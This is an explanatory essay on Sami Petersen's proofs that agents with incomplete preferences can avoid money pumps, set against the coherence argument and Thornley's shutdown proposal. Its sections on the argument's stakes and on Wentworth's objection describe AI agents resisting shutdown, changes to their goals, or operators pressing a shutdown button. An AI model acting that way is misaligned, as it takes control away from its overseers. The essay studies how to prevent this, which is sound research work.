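# Sami Petersen on incomplete preferences and the coherence argument for expected-utility maximization

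## What is the coherence argument, and how had it been challenged before Petersen's post?

Sami Petersen studied philosophy at the London School of Economics before becoming an economist, first at Oxford and then at Berkeley. In August 2023 Petersen posted *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a set of proofs that an agent can be unable to rank some of its options and still never follow a plan that is worse by its own preferences. The proofs bear on the coherence argument, which people in AI safety had used for about fifteen years to predict how very capable AI systems would behave.

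The prediction is that such systems will act like expected-utility maximizers. Maximizing expected utility means assigning a number, called a utility, to every outcome, multiplying each utility by the probability of its outcome, adding up the results for each action, and taking the action with the highest total. If a sure $40 has a utility of 6 for some agent, $100 a utility of 10 and nothing a utility of 0, the agent will take the $40 over a coin flip for $100, because the flip's expected utility is only 5. An agent counts as a maximizer even if it never does these calculations, as long as some set of utilities and probabilities fits all its choices.

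Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (February 2023), laid the argument out roughly as follows:

1. There are theorems by which any agent that does not fit the description of an expected-utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will fit the description of expected-utility maximizers.

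A dominated strategy is one that leaves the agent worse off than another available strategy in some respect it cares about, and better off in none. The usual example is a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but add up to a loss. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each upgrade. If it starts with C, a trader can sell it B, then A, then C again. The agent ends up with C, as it began, but has lost three pennies.

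Thornley traces the argument to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who wrote about self-improving AI in 2007. In "The basic AI drives", Omohundro held that expected utility can represent a system's preferences unless the system has vulnerabilities that "cause it to lose resources without benefit". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment, gave the argument its best-known form in the essay "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities". Yudkowsky wrote that if you aren't going around in circles or throwing away things you say you want, "we can see your behavior as corresponding to" the shape of expected utility. Yudkowsky also considered it significant that so many different theorems point to expected utility and that no rival theory has comparable support. Thornley's appendix quotes fourteen papers, posts and web pages that make some version of the claim.

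The argument mattered because people inferred from its conclusion that competent AI systems could be dangerous. An agent that maximizes a single utility function can usually score higher with more resources and power, almost whatever the function is. It also has a reason to resist being switched off or having its goals changed, since it would then score worse by its present goals. If competence alone tends to make AI systems into such agents, the danger exists even if nobody builds them that way on purpose.

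Before 2023, critics objected mostly to the step from the theorems to conclusions about real machines. *AI prediction case study 5*, a LessWrong analysis of Omohundro's paper, argues that even if an agent that doesn't follow the theory will predictably lose assets in certain circumstances, it does not directly follow that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximizer. Others pointed out that those circumstances might never arise. Thornley instead rejected the first premise, saying that the theorems do not exist.

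### Completeness and preferential gaps

The theorem people cite most often is the one John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. An agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximization if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
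- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it still does so after somebody mixes the same chance of Z into both.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

Completeness can seem to hold automatically, because an agent offered two options has to do something. On this view, either it reliably takes one option, which means it prefers that option, or it flips a coin, which means it must be indifferent.

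Thornley distinguishes two ways an agent can lack a preference between options. If the agent is indifferent, any slight improvement or worsening of one option breaks the tie. For example, an agent might have no preference between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills, but it will prefer one pot if a dollar is added to it or removed from the other. If the agent instead has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, a slight change may not create a preference. An agent with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might well remain undecided if offered an extra dollar with the egg. An indifferent agent finds each option at least as good as the other, while an agent with a preferential gap finds neither at least as good as the other, which completeness rules out. Flipping a coin to choose between two options therefore doesn't show which attitude an agent has, because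 it might do so in either case.

Under the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, an agent can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer only if its preferences are complete, so even one preferential gap rules this out. Anyone who wants to show that advanced AI will maximize expected utility therefore has to show that it will have no such gaps.

### Thornley's case against the theorems

None of the commonly cited theorems does that. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if they satisfy a list of axioms. It doesn't involve dominated strategies, money pumps or losses of any kind, and it doesn't show whether a competent agent must obey the axioms.

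The complete class theorem comes closer. It says that an agent's policy, a rule that fixes an action for each thing the agent might observe, maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the circumstances if and only if no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. This is a result about domination, but its proof assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive. In the comments under the post, Thornley explained where the proof fails without that assumption. An agent with gaps in its preferences has no single real-valued utility function, so its policy can't be written as a list of numbers, one for each circumstance. The proof gets its probabilities from a plane between the available policies and those that would dominate the agent's, and that plane can't be drawn without such lists.

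Omohundro had tried to derive expected-utility maximization from the absence of vulnerabilities, and on Thornley's reading the derivation fails at the same point. The penny-per-trade pump above works against an agent whose preferences run in a circle. An agent can avoid such circles without having transitive preferences, and transitive preferences can still be incomplete. Omohundro treated acyclicity, transitivity and completeness as a single condition.

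The remaining hope for the coherence argument is a money pump that targets completeness itself. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but Thornley notes that the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. Without completeness, those arguments no longer support the other three axioms.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the simplest such pump in 1997. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent would rather have A than A−, but there is a preferential gap between the album and either version of the egg.

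The agent starts with A. A trader offers B in exchange, and the agent may accept because it does not prefer A to B. The trader then offers A− for B, and the agent may accept again because it does not prefer B to A−. It now has the egg minus a dollar, though it knew from the start which trades were coming and could have kept the egg by not trading. Thornley calls this the single-souring money pump.

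The argument's weak point is that the agent's preferences permit each swap but don't require either, which makes the pump non-forcing. (Gustafsson has a forcing version, which relies on a further assumption about what can make a choice irrational.) An agent that takes the first swap and refuses the second ends up with the album without acting against any of its preferences. Thornley generalizes this into a policy of never choosing an option that you strictly disprefer to one you have already turned down. The agent in the example gave up A, so under this policy it would not choose A−.

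Thornley gives a short proof that this policy never makes the agent choose the worse of two available options. The proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows in advance which trades it will face, and that it can work backward from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces B and C. The policy forces it to take C only if B is worse than A, and this conflicts with its preferences only if C is worse than B. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A, so both remaining options would be worse than the one it turned down. The agent would have foreseen this and kept A, so the conflict never arises.

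The argument depends heavily on the second assumption. Thornley defends it by noting that if an agent loses out because it did not know what was coming, the problem is its lack of information, and we can infer little about its preferences. This reply is sound if the question is what rationality requires, but less sound for predictions about actual AI systems. In the comments, Thornley said he had become less convinced that the assumption is reasonable for such predictions.

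### What the commenters said

Much of the discussion was about the title. Several readers thought coherence theorems obviously exist, since von Neumann and Morgenstern proved one. One commenter said that by the same method you could write a post called "There are no voting impossibility theorems", observe that the assumptions of Arrow's theorem need not always hold, and accuse everyone who had used the phrase of an error. Thornley replied that he had taken his definition from the writers he was criticizing, and that people could apply the label to whatever they liked. The argument's first premise is false on a narrow definition, and on a looser one it may be true but the conclusion no longer follows from it. He also denied attacking a straw man. His target was the fairly modest claim that every agent who is not an expected-utility maximizer will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one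 situation.

He has the stronger argument on substance, but his critics have a point about the presentation. Although the definition is in the post's second sentence, a reader who sees only the title will get the wrong idea.

Another commenter offered to supply the missing theorem by arguing that whenever the agent cannot compare two goods, someone can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a money pump, since an agent with no preference has no reason to object. This treats an inability to compare the goods as indifference between them. As someone else replied, an indifferent agent has no reason to refuse a swap, but one that cannot compare the goods may well refuse, and an agent with Thornley's policy refuses exactly when the swap would complete the pump.

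A commenter raised a more damaging problem, which involves chance. Suppose the agent turns down a sure $10 for a coin flip that pays $100 or $5, which it prefers. It gets the $5 and is then offered $9 in exchange. The agent strictly disprefers $9 to the $10 it turned down, so the policy requires it to refuse. Thornley agreed that this was a flaw and restricted the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned the option down. The agent can then take the $9. It ends up with less than the $10 it could have had, but only through bad luck on a gamble it was right to want, and Thornley thinks this puts no pressure on it to revise its preferences. The commenter wanted to go further and have the agent apply its preferences first, then use the policy only to choose among the options that remain. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has a similar two-step structure.

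### Wentworth and Lorell's reply

Thornley's policy protects an agent from losing what it has. One commenter objected that an agent is also dominated when it passes up free money. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made this objection central to the case for completeness, though he had initially argued against completeness.

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes an agent that prefers both pepperoni pizza and mushroom pizza to plain cheese, likes a pizza with both toppings best, and between pepperoni and mushroom keeps whichever it has. Wentworth pictured it as a committee of two members, one who cares only about pepperoni and one who cares only about mushrooms, each of whom can veto any trade. Nobody can money-pump this committee, because every trade it accepts leaves both members at least as well off as before. He argued that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences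 that do not run in a circle. His real-world example was financial markets, which are the textbook case of a system nobody can exploit but in general have no single utility function.

In June 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell published "Why Not Subagents?", which argues that agents of this sort would not stay as they are. The trouble is that a committee with vetoes passes up sure gains. The pizza agent is enough to show it. It holds pepperoni. Someone offers mushroom instead, and anyone who accepts will then have the chance to trade the mushroom pizza for one with both toppings. The agent does not prefer mushroom to pepperoni, so it vetoes the first trade and never reaches the second. It eats pepperoni when it could have had both. (A footnote in Thornley's post describes the same weakness in the veto rule.)

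Wentworth and Lorell concluded that the members would make a contract in which each gives way on some trades in return for concessions on others, leaving both better off. A committee bound by enough such contracts trades as a single agent with complete preferences would. In a later comment under Petersen's post, Wentworth said that wherever subagents would trade with each other to imitate more complete preferences, a single agent with the same gaps in its preferences would precommit to act as they do. He added that he had never worked through the math.

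The case for completeness is easiest to see with quantities of goods. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the speaker J concedes that a system can be impossible to pump and still have no utility function, but says it must have one if it also never passes up certain gains. For example, a system might refuse to trade a mushroom for a pepper, and also refuse to trade a pepper for two mushrooms. Making both trades would have left it one mushroom richer. Any spread between the rates at which it buys and sells peppers allows a missed pair of trades like this, so it can be sure of missing none only if it buys and sells at the same rate. An agent with a single exchange rate between every two goods has no preferential gaps.

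The argument works only if both trades are on offer and the agent knows it. A commenter on Thornley's post made the related point that someone who cannot rank an apple against a banana will still trade the apple for a banana and $10,000. Turning down a much smaller sum is what traders call a bid-ask spread, and ordinary expected-utility maximizers also show one when they are unsure what things are worth.

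Thornley replied to Wentworth and Lorell that they had tested only one decision rule. The pizza case supports him. The agent misses a better pizza because the veto has it consider one trade at a time, not because of its preferences. An agent with the same preferences that looked one trade ahead would see that accepting the mushroom leads to a pizza it likes better than the one it has.

But looking ahead is not always enough. The second offer might instead be a slightly better pepperoni pizza, which the agent prefers to the one it holds but cannot rank against mushroom. The agent then cannot predict what it would pick at the second step, so keeping its present pizza seems acceptable. If it does keep it, it has again missed a sure improvement. Thornley's policy, taken literally, does not rule this out, because at the first step the agent has not yet turned anything down.

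The question also mattered for AI safety, because Thornley had by then proposed a way to build AI systems that let people shut them down, and the proposal relies on preferential gaps. If gaps doom an agent to dominated strategies, a capable system would be unlikely to keep them. Critics of the coherence argument still lacked a general decision rule, and Petersen set out to find one. He needed to prove that an agent following the rule avoids missed gains as well as losses, and never has to choose against its own preferences, in decision problems of any size, including those with chance events.

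## How can an agent with incomplete preferences avoid choosing something worse?

A money pump is one kind of dynamic choice problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes as a series of choices that serves your concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to them. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen distinguishes two degrees of immunity to money pumps. An agent is unexploitable if it is immune to forcing pumps, meaning its preferences never compel it to take a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it is also immune to non-forcing pumps, meaning its preferences never even permit a sure loss or a missed gain.

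An agent's preferences permit anything they compel, so every opportunistic agent is also unexploitable. Petersen calls an agent with both properties invulnerable, but acknowledges in a footnote that this is the same as being opportunistic. Thornley had already pointed out that nothing forces the owner of the Fabergé egg to make a series of trades that leaves it with the egg minus a dollar, but Petersen wanted a rule that forbids this.

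### Choosing from a single set of options

Any rule for avoiding worse options depends on what an agent with preferential gaps may choose from a single set of options. The standard rule for complete preferences is to choose an option at least as good as every other. If the agent has only two options and can't compare them, neither passes this test, so the rule permits no choice. The usual replacement is maximality, which permits any option unless the agent strictly prefers another available one.

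Petersen uses a stricter rule from the philosopher Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Bradley argues that if rationality doesn't require complete preferences, it doesn't require transitive ones either, because transitivity can force an agent to compare things it has no good way of comparing. His example is a teacher who knows her students' marks only as ranges:

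| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one student as better at a subject only if their ranges don't overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob because Ann is clearly better at maths and their English ranges overlap. She ranks Bob and Carol level because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, so she leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol, but Bradley thinks this is optional.

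The economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed a weaker condition in 1976, now called Suzumura consistency. If an agent considers X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then it must not strictly prefer Z to X, and the same goes for longer chains. The teacher meets this condition because she doesn't rank Carol above Ann. An agent that meets it can always fill in the gaps in its preferences to get a complete and transitive ranking, and if there are no gaps, its preferences are already transitive.

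Suppose the teacher has one prize to give. Maximality lets her choose Ann or Carol, since she ranks nobody above either of them. But she finds Carol exactly as good as Bob, and Bob shouldn't win while Ann, whom she prefers to him, is available. Under Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, the agent first drops every option that it strictly disprefers to an available one. It then drops any remaining option that it finds exactly as good as a dropped one, and repeats this until no more options drop out. The teacher drops Bob, then Carol, and gives the prize to Ann.

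Bradley proves that Strong Maximality and ordinary maximality always agree when preferences are transitive. A transitive teacher, for example, would rank Ann above Carol, so ordinary maximality would already exclude Carol. He also proves that, for finite sets of options, Strong Maximality always leaves at least one option if and only if preferences are Suzumura consistent. An agent that was indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but strictly preferred C to A, would violate this condition and would eliminate A, then B, then C.

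### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen represents a series of choices as a decision tree. At some branching points the agent chooses, at others chance decides, and every path ends in an outcome. A plan states what the agent will do at each choice it might reach, including after each possible chance event. Dynamic Strong Maximality, or DSM, makes a plan permissible at a given point in the tree if it meets two conditions:

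- (a) The plan is strongly maximal among the plans still available.
- (b) No other plan that meets condition (a) was more choiceworthy earlier.

One plan was more choiceworthy earlier than another if it was among the acceptable plans at the start and the other was not. In symbols, let S(n) be the set of strongly maximal plans at point n, with 0 as the start of the tree. Then p is permissible at n if p is in S(n) and there is no q in S(n) such that q is in S(0) and p is not. Condition (b) can be called the "look-back clause" because it refers back to the start of the tree.

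Chang's money pump illustrates the clause. The agent has three plans: keep A (the egg), swap once and keep B (the album), or swap twice and end up with A− (the egg minus a dollar). At the start, it drops the plan ending in A− because it strictly prefers A. It isn't indifferent between any two of the three outcomes, so it eliminates no other plans and may either keep A or swap once for B.

Suppose the agent swaps A for B. A is no longer available, and the agent has no preference between B and A−, so both are strongly maximal. If it considered only the remaining options, it could take A− and complete the pump. But at the start, ending up with B was acceptable and ending up with A− was not, so the look-back clause excludes A−. The agent may end up with A or B, and neither is worse than anything it could have had.

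Petersen's summary describes the clause a little differently, as picking a plan that "wasn't previously strictly dominated by any other such plan". The clause rules out A− because A− was unacceptable when A was available. If the wording meant comparing the two remaining plans directly, it would not rule out A−, because the agent never preferred B to A−.

In the sweetening version of the tree, the second offer is A+ (the egg plus a dollar) instead of A−. The agent strictly prefers A+ to A and can't rank B against either. At the start it drops the plan of keeping A, because it could get A+ instead. The other two plans both begin by swapping A for B, so it has to swap. At the second choice it may keep B or take A+, since both are strongly maximal and were acceptable from the start.

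The committee with vetoes considers one trade at a time, so it would refuse the first swap and keep A. An agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) avoids this mistake by comparing whole plans.

If the agent gives up A because A+ is available and then settles for B, it has not ended up with anything worse by its own preferences, because it doesn't prefer A or A+ to B. The choice can still seem odd, because the agent never preferred B to A either.

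Thornley's policy also excludes A− in the souring tree, but in the sweetening tree it lets the agent keep A. DSM also doesn't need Thornley's special exception for bad luck. In the coin-flip case that led to the exception, the agent that won only $5 can take the $9, because it rules out keeping the $5 before the look-back clause applies. The clause also never makes the agent act against its preferences, because it applies only to plans that are already strongly maximal.

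### What Petersen proves about myopic and naive agents

Decision theorists disagree about how agents should take their own future choices into account, so Petersen proves results for several kinds of agent.

According to Proposition 1, a myopic agent, which considers only the choice in front of it, is unexploitable if its preferences are Suzumura consistent, it uses Strong Maximality, and there are no chance events. A forcing pump would have to offer the agent something it strictly prefers at each step and still leave it with something worse than it had at first. That would be a cycle containing a strict preference, which Suzumura consistency rules out. Non-forcing pumps can still leave the agent worse off.

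A naive agent looks ahead through the whole tree, picks a plan and starts on it, assuming it will carry the plan out, though it may reconsider at each later choice. Petersen shows in Proposition 2 that if such an agent uses DSM and there are no chance events, any plan it accepts now will remain acceptable for as long as it is available, and any plan it accepts later would have been acceptable to it earlier. The agent can therefore reach all the strongly maximal outcomes in the tree and no others, which makes it opportunistic.

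As the agent moves through the tree, it loses options and gains none. Removing options never makes a strongly maximal plan unacceptable, so the plan the agent has been following remains acceptable. Since that plan was acceptable at the start, the look-back clause excludes every plan that was not acceptable then.

Petersen calls this unsurprising, and finds it less obvious that the result holds when chance is involved. Proposition 3 shows that it does, under three further assumptions. Under Material Planning, the agent values a plan that passes through a chance event by taking what the plan would do in each case and weighting it by the probability of that case. Under Preference Stability, the agent's preferences between plans don't change along the way. Under Plan-Independent Probabilities, the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

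An agent with gaps in its preferences has no single utility function to use in the weighting, so Petersen relies on a theorem of Bradley's that represents the agent by a set of utility functions. The agent weakly prefers one plan to another when every function in the set ranks the first at least as high as the second. Suppose an agent likes eggs and albums but can't say how many eggs an album is worth. One function might count eggs and another albums, and the agent prefers one plan to another if it expects more of one good and no less of the other.

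This agent also shows why it matters that the theorem is about plans. Suppose the agent can choose three eggs or one album if a coin lands heads, and one egg or three albums if it lands tails. Taking the eggs on heads and the albums on tails gives it an average of 1.5 of each. Taking the album on heads and the egg on tails gives it an average of only 0.5 of each, so it rejects that plan before the flip.

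But taking albums however the coin lands is an acceptable plan, yielding two albums on average, and so is always taking eggs. The agent may therefore take one album after heads, and it may take one egg after tails. If it chooses afresh once the coin has landed, it could be disposed to do both, which is the plan it rejected. So when there are chance events, DSM protects the agent from this only if it keeps to the plan it picked, or at least makes its later choices fit together.

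### Sophisticated and resolute agents

A naive agent has trouble when probabilities do depend on its plans. For example, a reliable predictor might fill a large transparent box with money only if it expects the agent, on seeing the money, to leave a smaller sum in a second box. Before the predictor acts, the agent's best plan is to leave the smaller sum, but once it sees the full box, it prefers to take both and changes its mind. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, and Bryan Skyrms and Gerard Rothfus devised a sequential form of it that violates Plan-Independent Probabilities. A naive agent with complete preferences would change its mind too.

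A sophisticated agent uses backward induction to predict its own later choices and plan around them. It works out what it would do at the last choice, takes that as given at the choice before, and so on back to the start. Steele's *Dynamic Decision Theory* describes this as the orthodox approach. The method fails when the agent has no preference between its later options, because it can't predict which one it will choose. In 1995, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz suggested a way around this. The agent splits the problem into one version for each option it might pick, solves each version, and chooses among the solutions.

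By Proposition 4, a sophisticated agent that uses Strong Maximality may fail to be opportunistic, even with splitting. Suppose the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but can't rank X against Z. It can take Z at once or move on to a choice between X and Y. Working backward, it sees that it would choose X over Y, so at the first step it compares only X and Z. Neither is better, so it may take Z, even though it strictly prefers Y to Z and could have had Y.

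The trouble comes from the order of the comparisons. Y would have excluded Z, but X has removed Y before the agent gets to Z. Under Strong Maximality, an option that is acceptable in a small set can become unacceptable in a larger one, even when another acceptable option from the small set remains acceptable. Backward induction looks only at the small sets. DSM corrects this because the look-back clause uses all three plans: at the start, X excludes Y and Y excludes Z, so only X is acceptable and the agent may not take Z. (A transitive agent would prefer X to Z and avoid this particular mistake without DSM.)

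Proposition 5 gives the general result that backward induction with DSM and splitting leads to a strongly maximal outcome when there are no chance events and preferences are Suzumura consistent. Proposition 6 extends the consistency result to chance events. It assumes Material Planning and Preference Stability but not Plan-Independent Probabilities, so it also covers Newcomb problems. There, a sophisticated agent knows that it would take both boxes, and never adopts a plan that it would later abandon. It will probably find the large box empty, as would a sophisticated agent with complete preferences.

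A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would later rather do something else. People in AI alignment discuss an informal version of this called "updatelessness". Petersen gives no derivation for resolute agents, because an agent that always carries out a plan it accepted at the start can't end up following one it rejected. This is correct, but it helps only those who accept resoluteness. Johan Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that using resoluteness to escape money pumps runs into problems when the approach is worked out in detail. The results for naive and sophisticated agents don't depend on that dispute, but they do let earlier options affect later choices, which some philosophers also reject.

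### What the theorems take for granted

The trees can be any finite size. Wentworth had suspected that counterexamples to his view work only in small trees, which leave out most of the trades a real agent could make. Petersen replied that the proofs don't depend on a tree's size or complexity. They apply whenever some tree faithfully represents the agent's problem and the agent chooses by the right rule. This answers the objection logically, but finding the strongly maximal plans in a very large tree could take far more computation than a real system has, and the theorems don't show how well an approximation would do.

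Petersen also assumes that the agent has precise beliefs, meaning it assigns a single probability to each event. Bradley's representation theorem allows for vague beliefs as well as incomplete preferences, but Petersen sets vague beliefs aside to keep the analysis simple. The results therefore cover an agent that can't rank an egg against an album, as long as it can say how likely it is to rain.

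Stable preferences are a more ordinary assumption. An agent whose preferences change partway through may pay to undo its own earlier trades, even if it maximizes expected utility. Petersen is comparing agents with incomplete preferences to agents with complete ones, so it is fair to set aside problems that affect both.

### The journal article

Petersen later turned the work into an article, "Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom", which his academic page lists as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. He left most of the original post unchanged, so its main text doesn't match the revised paper.

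In the article's abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, Petersen begins with the economist Robert Aumann's view that completeness neither describes people accurately nor has much appeal as a norm. Many people also think rationality requires consistency over time, and Petersen notes that the two views can conflict even in everyday decisions where nobody's preferences change. As in the post, the central question is how an agent with gaps in its preferences can choose consistently.

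The article assumes less about the choice rule than the post does, and more about the preferences. The post proposes one rule and proves that it is sufficient, while the article characterizes the most permissive preference-based rule that suffices. This is a stronger kind of result because it identifies how much freedom an agent can have. According to its abstract, however, the article requires transitive preferences, whereas most of the post needs only Suzumura consistency. An agent like Bradley's teacher doesn't meet that requirement, but the agents in the egg and pizza examples do. For them, Strong Maximality is the same as ordinary maximality, so they don't need the stricter rule that Petersen borrowed from Bradley.

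## Does such an agent end up acting as if its preferences were complete?

An agent could avoid dominated strategies and still end up acting as if it had no preferential gaps. In Chang's money pump, an agent that has swapped the egg (A) for the album (B) always refuses the egg minus a dollar (A−), just as it would if it preferred the album. If every choice adds a constraint like this, after enough choices nobody could tell the agent from one with complete preferences. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern, and uses "trammelling" to mean that repeated choice shrinks the set of options the agent's rule permits.

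### Thornley's shutdown proposal

The concern matters because Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to keep AI agents from resisting shutdown. A shutdown button is an obvious safeguard, but it's useless if the agent can stop people from pressing it. As *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) points out, an agent that always did what we wanted would shut down on request, but building one has proven difficult.

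Thornley's alternative is an agent that cares how well things go while it is running but not how long it runs. A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown, and its length is how long that takes. The agent has ordinary preferences between trajectories of the same length, and a preferential gap between any two of different lengths. Indifference wouldn't be enough, because an agent indifferent between shutting down at noon and at one o'clock would try to delay shutdown if the later time came with one extra coin.

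Thornley and his co-workers call this condition POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". According to *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), an agent can be useful with only these preferences, and having none between trajectories of different lengths might keep it from resisting shutdown. The training method rewards an agent for choosing randomly between lengths, in the hope that it then won't use resources to make one length more likely. The first experiments used simple agents moving around a grid.

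In 2025 Thornley developed the idea under the name POST-agency. He proved that an agent satisfying POST and some further conditions maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. He also argued that simple conditions are easier to train into an agent than a rule against resisting shutdown, because what counts as resisting depends on what people want. For example, an agent can stay on by manipulating its user or by satisfying them, and only the first counts as resisting.

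All of this requires gaps that last. If experience gradually turned them into preferences, the agent could come to care when it shuts down.

### Choices the agent foresees

Petersen's reply for known decision trees, written with Eric Chen, relies on Bradley's distinction between what an agent's preferences permit, what they require and what the agent chooses. If an agent can't rank two options, its preferences permit it to take either but don't require it to take one in particular. It will still end up with one of them, but that doesn't show that it preferred that option.

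*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Both are five metres away, in different directions. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict which one it will reach. But it chose its direction arbitrarily, and walking that way hasn't given it a preference between hay and water.

Petersen treats the money pump the same way. The agent had already ruled out A− at the start, so swapping the egg for the album didn't rule out anything further. Any later choices the agent had considered possible were already part of the tree, and its plan covered them. For example, an agent that chooses the album today may choose the egg tomorrow, as long as both plans were acceptable at the start.

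Petersen says this is a conceptual argument, not a formal result. It works if trammelling means losing permitted options after the start. It won't reassure anyone worried about what the agent does once it has picked a plan.

### Choices the agent did not foresee

The argument also doesn't cover choices the agent had never conceived of, which Petersen studies under the name "awareness growth". In these cases, the agent reaches what it thought was the end of the decision tree and discovers another choice, to which it had assigned no probability.

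Suppose the agent thinks it is choosing only between A and B, takes B, and then gets a surprise offer of A−. It has faced two separate choices and had no preference in either. If it always refuses A− because of its earlier choice, it rules out an option that its preferences allow. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling, but the agent has a good reason to refuse, because accepting would leave it with A− when it could have had A.

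To get this result, Petersen extends Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) to apply to a combined tree, made by attaching the new part to the old one. Among the options that are strongly maximal now, the agent favors any that are also strongly maximal in the combined tree, which include B but not A−.

Some surprises bring no new outcomes. For example, an agent that took the album might unexpectedly get a chance to swap it back for the egg. Both were acceptable before and still are, so it may end up with either. By Proposition 7, if a surprise in any tree without chance events leaves the set of available outcomes unchanged, the outcomes the agent may choose also stay the same.

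New outcomes cause more problems, especially for intransitive preferences. Suppose again that an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z but can't rank X against Z. It thinks it is choosing between X and Z, takes Z, and then learns that it can swap Z for Y. Only X is strongly maximal in the combined tree, and the agent can no longer get it. An agent with complete and transitive preferences would have taken X at the start. Petersen therefore requires transitivity for the remaining results.

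Proposition 8, again without chance events, gives a condition under which the agent may choose any available option, whatever it has discovered along the way. The agent must be unable to compare any two of those options, and there must be no outcome anywhere that it strictly prefers to any of them.

By Proposition 9, at least as many options stay open as there are comparability classes, no matter how the tree grows. The agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class, but no two from different classes.

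Suppose there are three classes of four ranked options each: a1 to a4, b1 to b4 and c1 to c4, with a1, b1 and c1 the best. The agent prefers no other option to these three, so it may always choose freely among them. It doesn't always have that freedom with the other nine. If the combined tree contains all twelve and the agent has to choose between b1 and a4, it must take b1, although it has no preference between them. Of the 48 pairs of options from different classes, 18 match the best option in one class with a lower-ranked option in another, and trammelling can settle the choice in all 18.

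Petersen describes the result as an upper bound on trammelling, set by the number of classes. It is easier to understand as a minimum number of options that stay open, which here is three out of twelve. The guarantee helps only when the best options are available. An agent that is rarely offered a1 or b1 will make most of its choices among options that the guarantee doesn't cover.

Proposition 9 also assumes that comparability is transitive, meaning that if the agent can compare P with Q and Q with R, it can compare P with R. The agent's preferences over the egg and the album may well violate this. An extra dollar doesn't settle the choice between them, but an extra million dollars probably would. The agent can then compare the egg with the egg plus a million, and the egg plus a million with the album, but not the egg with the album. Its options therefore don't divide into separate classes,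 so the count no longer applies. Proposition 8 still applies, because it requires only transitive preferences.

Thornley's trajectories fit the assumption much better. Trajectories of the same length form a class, and no number of coins makes a long trajectory comparable with a short one. But a real agent would rarely know when it will be shut down, so it would be choosing between gambles over trajectory lengths. Petersen left chance events under awareness growth for later work, though he suspected they wouldn't change the main conclusions.

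### Wentworth's objection

A couple of months after the post appeared, Wentworth replied that Petersen had defined trammelling in an unhelpful way. As he understood DSM, the agent picks a plan at the first moment and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so all the trammelling happens at the start. He thought it didn't matter that nobody knows beforehand which complete preferences the agent will act on.

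Wentworth's example was an agent with no preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed. DSM lets the agent pick a plan on which the button stays unpressed, and the agent may then stop its operators from pressing it. Wentworth wanted an agent that leaves the button alone, and for that purpose he didn't care which other plans it could have picked.

Petersen agreed that permitting both outcomes isn't enough to make shutdown safe, and said that the rest of Thornley's proposal has to do that. He denied that the agent acts as if its preferences were complete. Suppose it takes B when it could have had A, A+ or B. If the agent preferred B to A+, it would have to take B again next time, but it might take A+. It isn't indifferent between them either, because an indifferent agent would be sure to choose B+ (a slightly better B) over A+, and this one might not.

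So far, Wentworth and Petersen disagree mostly about what to call completion. Both accept that the agent could have chosen any of several plans, and that its moves are predictable once it has chosen one. Wentworth counts this predictable behavior as completion, while Petersen doesn't.

Wentworth then framed the question better, in terms of revealed preferences, the preferences an observer would infer from what the agent does. A useful agent that doesn't resist shutdown should spend resources to get better outcomes whether or not the shutdown button is pressed, but never to change whether it's pressed. Suppose the agent will spend resources to move from one outcome where the button is pressed to a better one, but not to move between either of them and some outcome where it isn't pressed. It can't be indifferent between the unpressed outcome and both pressed ones, because the unpressed outcome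 would then be exactly as good as two outcomes the agent ranks differently. The behavior we want therefore reveals a preferential gap. Wentworth's main crux was whether a capable agent using DSM would keep showing such a gap in a world with many opportunities to trade.

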